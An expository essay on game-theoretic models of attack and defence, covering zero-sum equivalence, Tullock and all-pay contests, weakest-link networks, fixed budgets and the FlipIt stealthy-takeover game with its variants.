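Two games are strategically equivalent when one can be turned into the other by rescaling each player's payoffs and adding terms that depend only on the opponent's action. Moulin and Vial proved in 1978 that no other change preserves every player's ranking of mixed strategies against every opposing strategy, as Heyman and Gupta (2019) recount in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*.

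There is a simple way to check whether a game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Pick two actions for each side, and for each player calculate

$$u(x,y) - u(x,y') - u(x',y) + u(x',y')$$

Anything that depends on only one side's action cancels, leaving the part of the payoff that comes from the two actions together. The game passes if, for a single positive number $\gamma$, the attacker's result is $-\gamma$ times the defender's for every choice of four actions. *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) turns a version of this test into an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the payoff table. On an ordinary desktop, the algorithm converted games with 10,000 actions a side in an average of 3.6 seconds. In one of the paper's examples, the sum of the two payoffs ranges from 0 to 19. That game passes with $\gamma = 2$ and is strategically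 equivalent to rock-paper-scissors, so both players should choose each action a third of the time.

The archive game passes too. The calculation gives 11 for the owner and −10 for the thief, so $\gamma = 10/11$, even though they disagree completely about which target matters. Passing is easy when each side has two actions, because there is only one calculation to make and the game passes whenever the two results have opposite signs. The original railway game, with fixed punishment and mismatched values, also passes (28 and −15).

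### Where the equivalence breaks down

The archive game fails the test if we add a third target, a painting worth 5 to both sides. Comparing a guard at target $i$ with a guard elsewhere, and a thief at $i$ with a thief at a target that neither guard covers, gives the owner's loss at $i$ and minus the thief's gain at $i$. So $\gamma$ has to equal the thief's gain divided by the owner's loss at every target, but those ratios are 0.2 for the archive, 8 for the jewellery and 1 for the painting. With three or more targets, this kind of game passes only if the two sides agree on the relative value of every target, which an airport and a terrorist are unlikely to do. Even when a security game fails the test, the defender's Nash strategy still solves a zero-sum game built from the attacker's payoffs alone, as Korzhyk and colleagues show.

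Costs that depend on both sides' actions cause a similar problem. Suppose the railway has two stretches of line, where sabotage does 20 and 40 units of harm, and a saboteur who meets a patrol suffers a punishment worth 10. The punishment applies only if both sides choose the same place, so it isn't separable. The required $\gamma$ is $(20+10)/20 = 1.5$ on one stretch and $(40+10)/40 = 1.25$ on the other. A punishment proportional to the harm would give the same $\gamma$ on both stretches, since it would act like a higher value of $\theta$, but a flat prison term doesn't. Dahan and Amin avoid the problem by charging the operator for everything sent, including what the attacker destroys. If the operator paid only on delivery, the attacker's choices would affect the transport bill.

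Some games that fail the test are still easy to solve. *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (Heyman, 2019) gives a fast method for recognising games that fail only because of one extra term, if that term is the product of a number set by the defender's action and a number set by the attacker's. An example is a penalty equal to the number of patrols times the number of attempted thefts. Earlier algorithms can then solve the simplified game in polynomial time.

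An insider is a more serious problem because it adds a third player. The bonuses still work, since each player's costs can be added in equal shares to the other two players' payoffs. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) does this for contests in which each player bears the cost of their own effort. But a three-player zero-sum game is no easier to solve than a two-player nonzero-sum game. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the other players' payoffs, and solving this new game means solving the original.

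In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (2016), Cai, Candogan and colleagues give a three-player zero-sum game in which two players have no fixed value. Ann, Bob and Carol (names added here) each show heads or tails, except that Ann can only show heads. Bob pays Ann 1 if their coins match, and Ann pays Bob 1 if they don't. Carol pays Bob 1 if their coins match, and Bob pays Carol 1 if they don't. If Carol shows heads, Bob breaks even whatever he does. If he always shows tails, Ann loses 1 and Carol wins 1; if he tosses his coin, everyone averages 0. Both are Nash equilibria, so Ann's and Carol's payoffs depend on a choice that makes no difference to Bob. Carol's safest strategy is to toss her own coin, but no equilibrium includes it.

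In that game every payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player contests, and Cai and colleagues prove that a linear program can still find a Nash equilibrium when such a game is zero-sum. Okamoto and colleagues' method also extends to several simultaneous attackers, provided that they don't collude and that the total harm is the sum of the harm each one does. A tip-off from an insider doesn't fit this pattern because its value to the thief depends on where the guard is and which target the thief then picks, so a single payoff depends on all three players' choices together. The defender can reduce the game to two players by assuming that the thief and the insider pool their gains and act as one, in which case any side payment between them cancels. This assumption is cautious, but it leaves out the possibility that the insider might refuse to help the thief.

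## How do unequal costs change what each side does?

In the two-road network of Okamoto and colleagues, a higher attack cost changed how the sender split traffic between the roads but did not change the attacker's probability of attacking each road. Most newcomers expect the cost to change the attacker's behavior and not the sender's. For any cost $c$ of attacking the top road, let $f$ be the share of traffic on that road and $p$ the probability that the attacker hits it. An attack on the top road does up to 102 units of harm. An attack on the bottom road does up to 3 units and is free.

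As in the archive game, each side has to leave the other indifferent. The attacker is indifferent between the roads when

$$102f - c = 3(1-f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{3+c}{105}$$

and the sender is indifferent when

$$102p = 3(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{3}{105}$$

The attack cost $c$ is in the first equation, which fixes the sender's traffic, and not in the second, which fixes the attacker's odds.

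If the sender didn't react to the higher cost, the attacker would give up on the top road and always hit the bottom one. The sender would then move traffic to the top road until it carried enough to justify the cost of attacking it. The attacker can't hit the top road less often than before, because then it would be the safer road and the sender would move all the traffic there.

| Cost of attacking the top road | Traffic on the top road | Sender's expected loss | Attacker's expected payoff |
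|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/105 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| 50 | 53/105 | 2.91 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 103/105 | 2.91 | 0.06 |
| More than 102 | All | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker can't observe the sender's plan first, a sender who paid to make attacks on the top road more expensive would gain nothing until the cost passed 102, and then the whole loss would disappear. Adding the same cost to both roads doesn't change the odds either, because it cancels from the first equation. If every attack cost 2, both sides would act as if attacks were free. Above 2.91, the attacker would stop attacking.

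The sender's costs likewise change what the attacker does. With a toll of 1 for sending all the traffic by the top road, the second equation becomes $102p + 1 = 3(1-p)$, and the attacker hits that road 2 times in 105 instead of 3. Dahan and Amin find a similar pattern in their network, where the operator's expected transport cost falls as the attacker values lost goods more, and the attacker's expected spending rises as the operator values delivered goods more.

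### When effort buys a chance of winning

In the road network, the players choose where to act. In many conflicts they also choose how hard to try, and then a player's own costs matter directly. The standard model is a contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying. If the defender puts in effort $x$ and the attacker puts in effort $y$, the defender wins with probability $x/(x+y)$. Let $v_D$ and $v_A$ be what winning is worth to each side, and $c_D$ and $c_A$ what each pays per unit of effort. The expected payoffs are

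$$\text{defender: } \frac{x}{x+y}v_D - c_D x \qquad \text{attacker: } \frac{y}{x+y}v_A - c_A y$$

Each side adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

$$\frac{y}{(x+y)^2}v_D = c_D \qquad \frac{x}{(x+y)^2}v_A = c_A$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{x}{y} = \frac{v_D/c_D}{v_A/c_A}$$

So all that matters about each side is its value divided by its unit cost, which we call its strength, $s$. A player who values the prize twice as much behaves like one who pays half as much for effort. If $P = s_D/(s_D+s_A)$ is the defender's chance of winning, the defender spends $v_D P(1-P)$ and expects a payoff of $v_D P^2$. The attacker's formulas are the same, with $v_A$ in place of $v_D$ and with $P$ and $1-P$ swapped.

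Suppose both sides value the prize at 10, and effort costs the defender 4 per unit and the attacker 1. Their strengths, value divided by unit cost, are 2.5 and 10, so the defender wins 20 per cent of the time. The defender exerts 0.4 units of effort and the attacker 1.6, but both spend 1.6 because the defender's effort costs four times as much per unit. The expected payoffs are 0.4 for the defender and 6.4 for the attacker. In this contest, two sides with the same value always spend the same amount, however unequal their costs are, so equal security budgets do not show that the sides are equally likely to win.

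If the attacker's unit cost doubles to 2, the attacker's effort falls to 1.11 and the defender's rises to 0.56. The defender now has a one in three chance of winning, which makes more effort worthwhile. But if the attacker's cost doubles from 4 to 8, the defender's effort falls from 0.63 to 0.56, because a smaller effort is enough against a weak opponent. The defender tries hardest when the two are evenly matched, which is also when they waste the most money, 5 in total or half the value of the prize.

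A player never drops out of a two-player contest, but one may drop out when there are three. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), which analyzes contests with unequal values and costs, states that a player stays out of a three-player contest if their ratio of unit cost to value is more than the sum of the other two players' ratios. In the example, the ratio is 0.4 for the defender and 0.1 for the attacker. If a second, identical attacker competes for the same prize, the defender drops out because 0.4 is more than 0.1 + 0.1.

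### When the higher effort wins outright

Now suppose the side that puts in more effort always wins, and neither side can recover its effort. Economists call this an all-pay auction. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, used it to explain why so few interested parties lobby for a political favour. They found that when the parties value the favour unequally, those who value it less stay out. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out all of the auction's equilibria.

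No definite pair of efforts is stable. Each side would like to go just above the other, until effort reaches 2.5, where the defender would be paying 10 to win 10. The defender then gives up, the attacker cuts back to almost nothing, and the defender comes back in. So both sides have to randomise. In equilibrium the attacker picks an effort between 0 and 2.5, with every level equally likely. The defender does nothing three times in four, and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way. An attacker who puts in $y$ expects

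$$10\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{y}{2.5}\right) - y = 7.5$$

and a defender who puts in $x$ expects

$$10\cdot\frac{x}{2.5} - 4x = 0$$

so neither can do better by favouring one level over another. The defender wins one time in eight and expects a payoff of zero.

The defender still expects to gain nothing even when its cost disadvantage is small, such as a unit cost of 1.01 against the attacker's 1. The table shows what happens as the defender's unit cost falls and the attacker's stays at 1.

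| Defender's unit cost | Effort buys a chance: defender wins | Defender's payoff | Higher effort wins: defender wins | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.40 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.11 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 4.44 | 75% | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 6.40 | 87.5% | 7.50 |

In the all-pay contest, a defender who cuts costs from 4 to 1 wins four times as often but is no better off, because the extra spending offsets the extra winnings. Cutting costs makes the defender better off only once they fall below the attacker's.

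The all-pay contest also behaves like the road network. If the attacker's unit cost doubles from 1 to 2, the attacker's efforts don't change, but the defender takes part half the time instead of a quarter. When both sides value the prize equally, the defender's chance of taking part is the attacker's unit cost divided by the defender's. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) finds the same rule in some contests fought on many battlefields at once, even though luck affects the result on each one. In those contests, unequal costs change only how often the higher-cost side takes part.

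The number of attackers matters little to a stronger defender, as long as the attackers don't work together. Suppose the defender's strength is 20 and several rival attackers each have a strength of 10. Baye and colleagues show that there are infinitely many equilibria, which differ in how many attackers are active and how much is spent in total. But the defender's payoff is the same in all of them, and so is the chance that nobody attacks, which is $(20-10)/20$, or one half.

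### What makes a cost advantage decisive

The two contests are ends of a scale. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, describes the technology of conflict with an exponent $m$:

$$\text{defender's chance of winning} = \frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

With $m=1$ this is Tullock's contest, and as $m$ grows it approaches the all-pay contest. The exponent $m$ determines how much a lead in effort matters relative to luck. A side that puts in twice as much effort as the other wins 67 per cent of the time when $m=1$, 80 per cent when $m=2$ and 97 per cent when $m=5$.

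For low exponents, the efforts stay in the same proportion as the strengths, so a defender who is four times weaker wins with probability $P = 1/(1+4^m)$. Each side now spends $m$ times as much as $10P(1-P)$, which leaves the defender

$$10P\,[1 - m(1-P)]$$

| Exponent $m$ | Defender wins | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 2.22 | 5.56 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.40 | 6.40 |
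| 1.1 | 18% | 0.17 | 6.60 |
| 2 or more | 12.5% | 0 | 7.50 |

The defender's payoff reaches zero when $m$ is about 1.19. Beyond that, the defender would rather do nothing than keep up with the attacker, so the equilibrium in which each side chooses a definite effort no longer exists. At $m=2$ the results are the same as in the all-pay contest, although luck still plays a large part. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gives conditions under which every equilibrium of a slightly noisy contest has the same payoffs and total effort as the all-pay one. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, find an equilibrium with the all-pay payoffs in a wide class of noisy contests. A defender therefore needs to know only whether the decisiveness of effort is above or below a fairly modest level, not its exact value. *Optimal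 Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (2022) adds that an exponent of 2 or more gives the stronger player the best chance of winning, so the weaker side does better when luck matters more.

The exponent in a real conflict is harder to determine. A drill either gets through a safe door before morning or it doesn't, which suggests a high exponent. Whether a patrol meets a saboteur on a railway depends on timing and weather, which suggests a low one. An advantage also matters less when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If the cost of effort grows with its square, because guards on a double shift want more pay, then a contest with an exponent of 2 works like one with an exponent of 1 and a constant cost per unit of effort.

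Hirshleifer's main complaint is about the ratio formula itself. It implies that a side which puts in nothing loses everything to an opponent who puts in anything at all, so neither peace nor surrender can be an equilibrium in definite efforts. He proposes a formula based on the difference in effort:

$$\text{defender's chance of winning} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(y-x)}}$$

Here $k$ measures how decisive a lead is. Hirshleifer thinks that the ratio of efforts suits an open battlefield with full information, and that the difference between efforts suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and tired victors. In one of his examples, $k$ is 0.04, both sides value the prize at 100, and neither makes any effort. In another, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, which is equivalent to a fourfold difference in costs. The stronger side puts in 65.8, and the weaker puts in nothing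 but still wins 6.7 per cent of the time. This is probably closer to how a small firm deals with a capable hacker than a formula in which the firm always makes some effort. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* reports that this contest also comes to resemble the all-pay one as $k$ grows.

### Fixed budgets

In the models so far, each side buys as much effort as is worth the money. A security department often has a fixed staff instead, and saves nothing by leaving people idle. The oldest model of this is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Each side divides a fixed force among several battlefields, the larger force wins each one, and both sides try to win as many as they can. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) point out that only the budget connects the battlefields, because a guard posted at one isn't available for another.

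Unit costs still matter here only because they determine how large a force the budget buys. If both sides have 8 to spend and their unit costs are 4 and 1, the defender has a force of 2 and the attacker 8. With enough battlefields, the equilibrium on each one looks like the all-pay contest. The attacker's force is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The defender, with a quarter as many troops, can match that on only a quarter of the battlefields, so it leaves the rest empty and wins one battlefield in eight. That's the same share as before, but now neither side can save money by staying out.

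A budget can also act as a ceiling on spending, and a low ceiling can benefit a weak defender if it is public and nobody can raise it. In the contest where effort raises the chance of winning, the defender with a unit cost of 4 would spend 1.6 if it had no limit. If it can spend only 1, and the attacker knows this, the attacker's effort falls from 1.6 to 1.33. The defender then wins 16 per cent of the time instead of 20, which lowers its expected winnings by 0.42, but it spends 0.6 less, so its payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58. The attacker gains as well. If instead the attacker can spend only 1, the defender raises its spending to 2.32, wins 37 per cent of the time and expects a payoff of 1.35.

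### Holding every point at once

Many defenders have to protect everything, while the attacker needs only one success. One breach is enough to flood an island behind a ring of dikes, and one cut is enough to stop a pipeline. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Kovenock and Roberson solve it for targets where the higher effort wins outright. With $n$ targets, the outcome depends on

$$\alpha = \frac{s_D}{n\,s_A}$$

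If $\alpha$ is at least 1, the defender's expected payoff is $v_D(1 - 1/\alpha)$, and the attacker does not attack with probability $1 - 1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the defender's expected payoff is zero, and the defender leaves every target undefended with probability $1-\alpha$. Protecting $n$ targets is therefore as hard as protecting one target at $n$ times the unit cost.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, had already studied the version in which effort raises the chance of winning a target but doesn't guarantee it. There too, a defender with enough targets to protect has an expected payoff of zero and sometimes surrenders without a fight, even with an advantage at every target. The next table gives the defender's payoffs when each unit of effort costs the defender 1 and the attacker 4, and the prize is worth 10 to both.

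| Number of targets | Defender's payoff if the higher effort wins | Defender's payoff if effort buys a chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.50 | 6.40 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.84 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the version where more effort only raises the chance of winning, the attacker attacks every target, because the first bit of effort at each one is the most productive and each attack succeeds or fails independently. In the version where the higher effort always wins, the attacker attacks only one target, chosen at random. The defender can discourage multiple attacks by guarding all the targets equally heavily on any given day and varying the level from day to day. An attacker who fails at one target would then have failed with the same effort at any other, so a second attack adds cost without improving the chance of success.

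Spare copies have the opposite effect. Suppose the defender with four targets installs a duplicate of each, so the attacker has to beat both copies of a target to do any damage. In Kovenock and Roberson's formula, each pair counts as half a target, so $n$ falls from 4 to 2 and the defender's payoff rises from 0 to 5, less the price of the duplicates. Doubling the attacker's unit cost would have had the same effect. The defender only has to guard one copy from each pair, chosen at random.

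Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University. Each student played 40 rounds with four targets, switching roles along the way. Holding all four was worth 200 tokens to the defender, and taking one was worth 40 or 80 to the attacker. In theory, doubling the attacker's prize is equivalent to halving the attacker's unit cost.

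When the higher effort won, the students stayed close to the theory. Attackers hit at most one target 89 per cent of the time when success was worth 40 and 81 per cent when it was worth 80. Against the stronger attacker, the theory predicted that defenders would leave every target undefended 37.5 per cent of the time, and they did so 30 per cent of the time. Defenders' average effort per target fell from 24.4 to 15.8 as the attacker got stronger, in line with the prediction that a cheaper attack discourages the defender.

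The theory's predictions were less accurate when more effort raised the chance of winning but did not guarantee it. The theory predicted that attackers would hit all four targets every time, but they did so only 24 to 32 per cent of the time, and more than half the time they hit at most one. It also predicted that defenders would cut their average effort per target from 16.1 to 13.1 when the attacker got stronger, but their average stayed at about 19. Both sides spent 21 to 47 per cent more than predicted, as people usually do in contest experiments.

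Kovenock and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one target is a natural rule of thumb when one success is enough. If so, the all-pay results that fit the theory are weaker support for it, because the same rule of thumb would produce them. The students also had little reason to abandon the rule. When the researchers matched the attackers' choices against randomly drawn defences, attacks on a single target earned an average of 2.84 tokens and attacks on all four earned 3.13. With the stronger attacker, single-target attacks earned slightly more, at 23.11 against 22.83. Attacks on all four earned clearly more only after the researchers excluded the heaviest spenders.

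## What do unequal costs do when control is contested in secret?

In the contests described so far, both sides learn who won. An advanced attacker tries to hide a win from the defender by breaking in quietly and reading files until the defender happens to reset access. The defender has to decide how often to reset it without knowing whether an attacker has got in. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game.

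Two players, a defender and an attacker, want to control one resource, such as a password or a server. Each can press a button at any moment to take control, or to keep it if they already have it. Each press costs that player a fixed amount. The player then sees from a light whether control has changed hands. Neither player can see the other's button, so each sometimes bears the cost of a move that changes nothing. The defender starts in control and the game never ends. Each player's payoff is the share of time they spend in control, minus the cost of their moves per unit of time.

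Suppose time is measured in days and a day of control is worth 1. A move cost $C_A$ of 0.5 then means an attack costs the value of half a day of control.

The two sides' shares of time in control always add up to 1, so their total payoff is 1 minus what they spend. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues) and *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) ignore this spending when they call FlipIt a zero-sum game. But the costs are separable, so the bonus argument applies and FlipIt has the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game.

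### Both sides on a timetable

In the simplest version, each side moves at regular intervals and picks its starting time at random. Let the defender move $d$ times a day and the attacker $a$ times a day, and suppose that the defender moves at least as often. The defender's moves are $1/d$ days apart. The attacker moves in any one of these gaps with probability $a/d$, at a random point in the gap, and so keeps control for half of it on average. The attacker's share of the time is therefore $a/2d$, and the payoffs are

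$$\text{defender: } 1 - \frac{a}{2d} - C_D d \qquad \text{attacker: } a\left(\frac{1}{2d} - C_A\right)$$

The attacker's best response depends on the sign of the bracket. If $d$ is below $1/(2C_A)$, each attack earns more than it costs, and the attacker should speed up until it is the faster side. If $d$ is above $1/(2C_A)$, the gaps are so short that half a gap is worth less than an attack costs, and the attacker should not attack. If $d$ is exactly $1/(2C_A)$, the attacker is indifferent among all rates up to $d$.

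The defender should speed up until one more move costs as much as it brings in, which happens when $a/(2d^2) = C_D$. Putting the two conditions together gives the Nash equilibrium:

$$d = \frac{1}{2C_A} \qquad a = \frac{C_D}{2C_A^2}$$

The defender is the faster side only if $C_D$ is no more than $C_A$. The attacker then controls the resource for a share $C_D/(2C_A)$ of the time and has a payoff of zero, while the defender's payoff is $1 - C_D/C_A$. If the defender has the higher move cost, the same formulas hold with the two sides swapped, so the side with the higher cost always has a payoff of zero.

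The table keeps the attacker's move cost at 0.5.

| Defender's move cost | Defender's moves per day | Attacker's moves per day | Defender in control | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 0.25 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0 |

With a move cost of 1, the defender controls the resource a quarter of the time and spends all the value of that control on moves. If the defender's move cost falls to 0.25, the two players' positions are reversed. In the bottom three rows, the defender's rate stays the same and the attacker slows down as the defender's move cost falls, because the attacker has to move just often enough to keep the defender moving once a day.

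These are exactly the shares and payoffs of the all-pay contest for a prize worth 1. If both sides instead moved at completely random times, the formulas in *FlipThem* would give the defender a share of $d/(d+a)$, which is Tullock's contest with moves in place of effort. With equal costs, each side would then have a payoff of 0.25 instead of zero. But each side would have reason to switch to a regular timetable. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, between players who get no feedback, a regular timetable beats any other schedule that has the same average rate and draws each gap between moves independently. An irregular schedule wastes moves, because the second of two moves close together adds little and a long gap leaves the opponent in control for a long time.

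*Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) shows that when the two sides value control differently, only each side's cost relative to its value matters, as in the contests. In the paper's example, the two sides contest a cloud service that sends steering commands to a driverless vehicle. If the vehicle rejects commands that look risky, control is worth less to the attacker, which has the same effect as raising the cost of attacks. How far the vehicle should trust the cloud depends in turn on how often the attacker controls the cloud, so the vehicle's trust and the contest for control have to be solved together.

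### When the attacker learns the defender's timing

Now suppose that each time the attacker moves, it also learns exactly when the defender last moved. If the defender moves on a regular timetable, the attacker can predict every future defence after one or two attacks. It then strikes just after each defence and controls the resource almost all the time. A defender who moves once a day at a cost of 0.25 per move loses 0.25 a day and gets almost no control in return.

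The defender can still drive this attacker out by moving more than $1/C_A$ times a day, because even holding control for the whole interval between two defender moves is then worth less than the cost of an attack. That is twice the rate needed against an attacker with no feedback. The defender's payoff is then just under $1 - C_D/C_A$, which is positive only if the defender has the lower cost.

The defender can instead make the timing of moves unpredictable. With exponential timing, the chance of a move in the next minute is the same however long ago the last move was, so knowing when the defender last moved doesn't help the attacker predict the next move. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best response is to ignore this information and attack at regular intervals, or to give up if the defender averages at least $1/C_A$ moves a day.

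The defender can do better than exponential timing, because exponential timing sometimes produces two moves in quick succession. Van Dijk and colleagues also simulated a "delayed exponential" defence, which waits a fixed time after each move and then starts the random wait. The table gives the defender's payoff from the best version of each defence.

| Cost ratio $C_A/C_D$ | Exponential | Delayed exponential |
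|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

In the row with a cost ratio of 2, each move cost the defender 5 and the attacker 10. The exponential defender moved every 10 time units on average. The delayed defender waited 12 units plus a random time averaging about 6, so it moved about every 18 units, and the attacker still gave up. Attacking the delayed defender at a random moment would have gained about 10 units of control, which only matched the cost of the attack.

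In the top two rows, the defender does slightly better than the zero in the table of timetables, even though the attacker is better informed, because the defender here commits to a rate in advance. Nobody has worked out the best random schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues leave open whether any schedule is best against every attacker of this kind, and they found their delayed schedules by searching a limited grid.

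### Three lessons for defenders

Van Dijk and colleagues draw three practical lessons from the game. One is to design systems on the assumption that attackers will repeatedly take them over completely and steal the cryptographic keys. They cite a US National Security Agency official who said the agency assumes parts of its own systems are already compromised. This lesson is an assumption of the game, not a result, but the game gives defenders who accept it a way to decide how often to change keys or reinstall machines.

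Another lesson is to lower the cost of defensive moves enough to drive the attacker out. Van Dijk and colleagues see most promise in virtual machines, simulated computers that a company can replace with a clean copy much more easily than it can reinstall a physical one. They also say that a player who lowers their move cost benefits no matter what the opponent does. That's true if the opponent's behaviour stays the same, but in equilibrium, as in the all-pay contest, the defender benefits only once their cost is lower than the attacker's.

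There is weaker support for the last lesson, which is to monitor systems closely because any feedback about the opponent helps. Most of the results concern an attacker who gets feedback, and that feedback is worthless against an exponential defence. The claim that a defender with feedback can do better is a conjecture in the same paper. Experiments in which people played FlipIt against a computer offer some support. According to *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, by Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, the players improved with practice and generally did better when they knew more about the computer's strategy.

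### When an attack takes time

The most common objection to FlipIt is that it assumes a takeover is instant and total. Real attackers need days or weeks to get in, and they tend to notice when the defender has removed them, since a stolen password stops working. Laszka and colleagues change the game so that the attacker sees every defensive move immediately and each attack takes a random time to succeed, $T$ days on average.

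The attacker should then either start again immediately after every defence or never attack, because waiting only shortens the stay. Suppose the defender resets the system every $\delta$ days and a day of control is worth 1. The system stays clean for an average of $T(1-e^{-\delta/T})$ days after each reset. The defender's best interval is the one that solves

$$C_D = T\left(1-e^{-\delta/T}\right) - \delta e^{-\delta/T}$$

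The right-hand side is always less than $T$, so the defender should never reset if a reset costs at least as much as the average time an attacker takes to get back in. If an attack takes 10 days on average and a reset costs 2.64 days of control, the best interval between resets is 10 days. The attacker then controls the system for an average of 3.68 days out of every 10, and attacks as long as that control is worth more than $C_A$.

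Laszka and colleagues prove that regular resets are the defender's best policy here, and note that this contradicts the advice to be unpredictable. The difference comes from what the attacker knows. In FlipIt, the attacker learns about the defender's moves only by attacking, so an irregular schedule can leave the attacker locked out without knowing it. An attacker who sees each reset as it happens can't be fooled like this, so irregular gaps just waste resets. Which advice applies depends on whether the attacker would notice a reset straight away. Regular password changes are fine against a spy who logs in to a stolen email account every day.

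If $C_A$ is above 3.68 in the example, Laszka and colleagues find no equilibrium. Resets every 10 days make attacking unprofitable, so the attacker stops. The defender then has no reason to keep resetting, but once the resets stop, the attacker comes back.

Non-targeted attackers, such as senders of mass phishing emails and builders of botnets, can break this cycle. They have so many victims that no single defender affects how often they strike. Suppose they infect the system after 10 days on average and each day of infection costs the defender 1. The defender should then reset every 10 days because of these attacks alone. A targeted attacker with a move cost of 4 stays away, and the defender keeps resetting anyway. The non-targeted attacks still cost the defender money, and Laszka and colleagues show that enough attacks of either kind can make the defender give up.

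*FlipLeakage*, by Farhang and Grossklags, disputes a different part of the same assumption. An attacker can read some files before the attack is complete, a reset may not remove every foothold, and no reset can undo a leak. In their game, the attacker's control grows steadily during the attack, and the attacker keeps a random fraction of it after each reset. When an attack takes 3.3 days on average and a reset costs 0.4, the defender should reset about every 1.5 days. With the same numbers, the formula of Laszka and colleagues gives about 2 days, because in their model the attacker gains nothing until the attack is complete. Farhang and Grossklags assume that resets are regular, citing Microsoft's security updates on the second Tuesday of each month and Oracle's quarterly ones.

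### Limited staff and several targets

FlipIt doesn't limit how often either side can move. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest adding budgets, and even a loose one can matter a great deal. In equilibrium, the defender with a cost of 0.25 should move once a day against an attacker with a cost of 0.5. If there are only enough staff for 0.8 moves a day, each attack becomes worth more than it costs, and the attacker speeds up from 0.5 moves a day to 0.89. The defender's share of control falls from 75 to 45 per cent, and the defender's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The drop is so large because the attacker is indifferent about attacking when the defender moves at the equilibrium rate, and any slower rate makes attacking worthwhile.

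In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) model an attacker and a defender who each have a budget and compete for control of several machines. As in the game of Laszka and colleagues, attacks take time and the attacker sees the resets. But here the attacker can attack after only some of the resets, which is probably why this game always has an equilibrium (at least when each machine takes a fixed time to break into). If the attacker always attacks a machine immediately after a reset, each reset keeps the machine clean for exactly as long as the break-in takes. The defender therefore ranks machines by the value of this clean time minus the cost of the reset, and may leave the lowest-ranked machines to the attacker.

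The game may have more than one equilibrium. In an example with two equally valuable servers, the first takes two days to break into and costs 0.2 to reset, and the second takes one day and costs 0.8. The defender can make at most one reset every three days across both. In one equilibrium the defender divides the resets equally and loses 1.02 a day. In the others the defender uses every reset on the first server and loses between 1.13 and 1.17 a day. Unlike FlipIt, this game isn't equivalent to a zero-sum game, because the attacker has to pay for a new attack after a reset, so the attacker's spending depends on how often the defender moves.

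In *FlipThem*, the attacker may need to control all the machines at once, as when several people's keys are needed to open a vault, or any one of them may be enough. Suppose the attacker needs all five of five keys. On average, the attacker steals each key once a day and the defender changes each key once a day, with exponentially distributed times between moves. If both sides act on each key independently, the attacker holds all five only 3 per cent of the time. Stealing all five at once raises this to 17 per cent, and if the defender also changes all five at once, it rises to 50 per cent. The defender should therefore spread the changes out, since one fresh key is enough to keep the attacker out. If the attacker needs only one key, the defender should normally change them all together.

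Laszka, Horvath and colleagues also looked for equilibria in a wider class of strategies for two resources by having each side respond to the other in turn. The process almost always cycled, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that there was no equilibrium. Many later models still use a single resource. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which adds an insider, keeps the rule that nobody can control part of the resource and builds on the version of the game in which players move at regular intervals.

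### Costs that nobody knows exactly

All these calculations assume that each side knows the other's costs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players could learn these costs from past data and knowledge of the field, and Farhang and Grossklags leave uncertainty about them to later work. But Anderson and colleagues, who had far more data than most companies do, were reasonably sure only of the orders of magnitude of cybercrime's costs.

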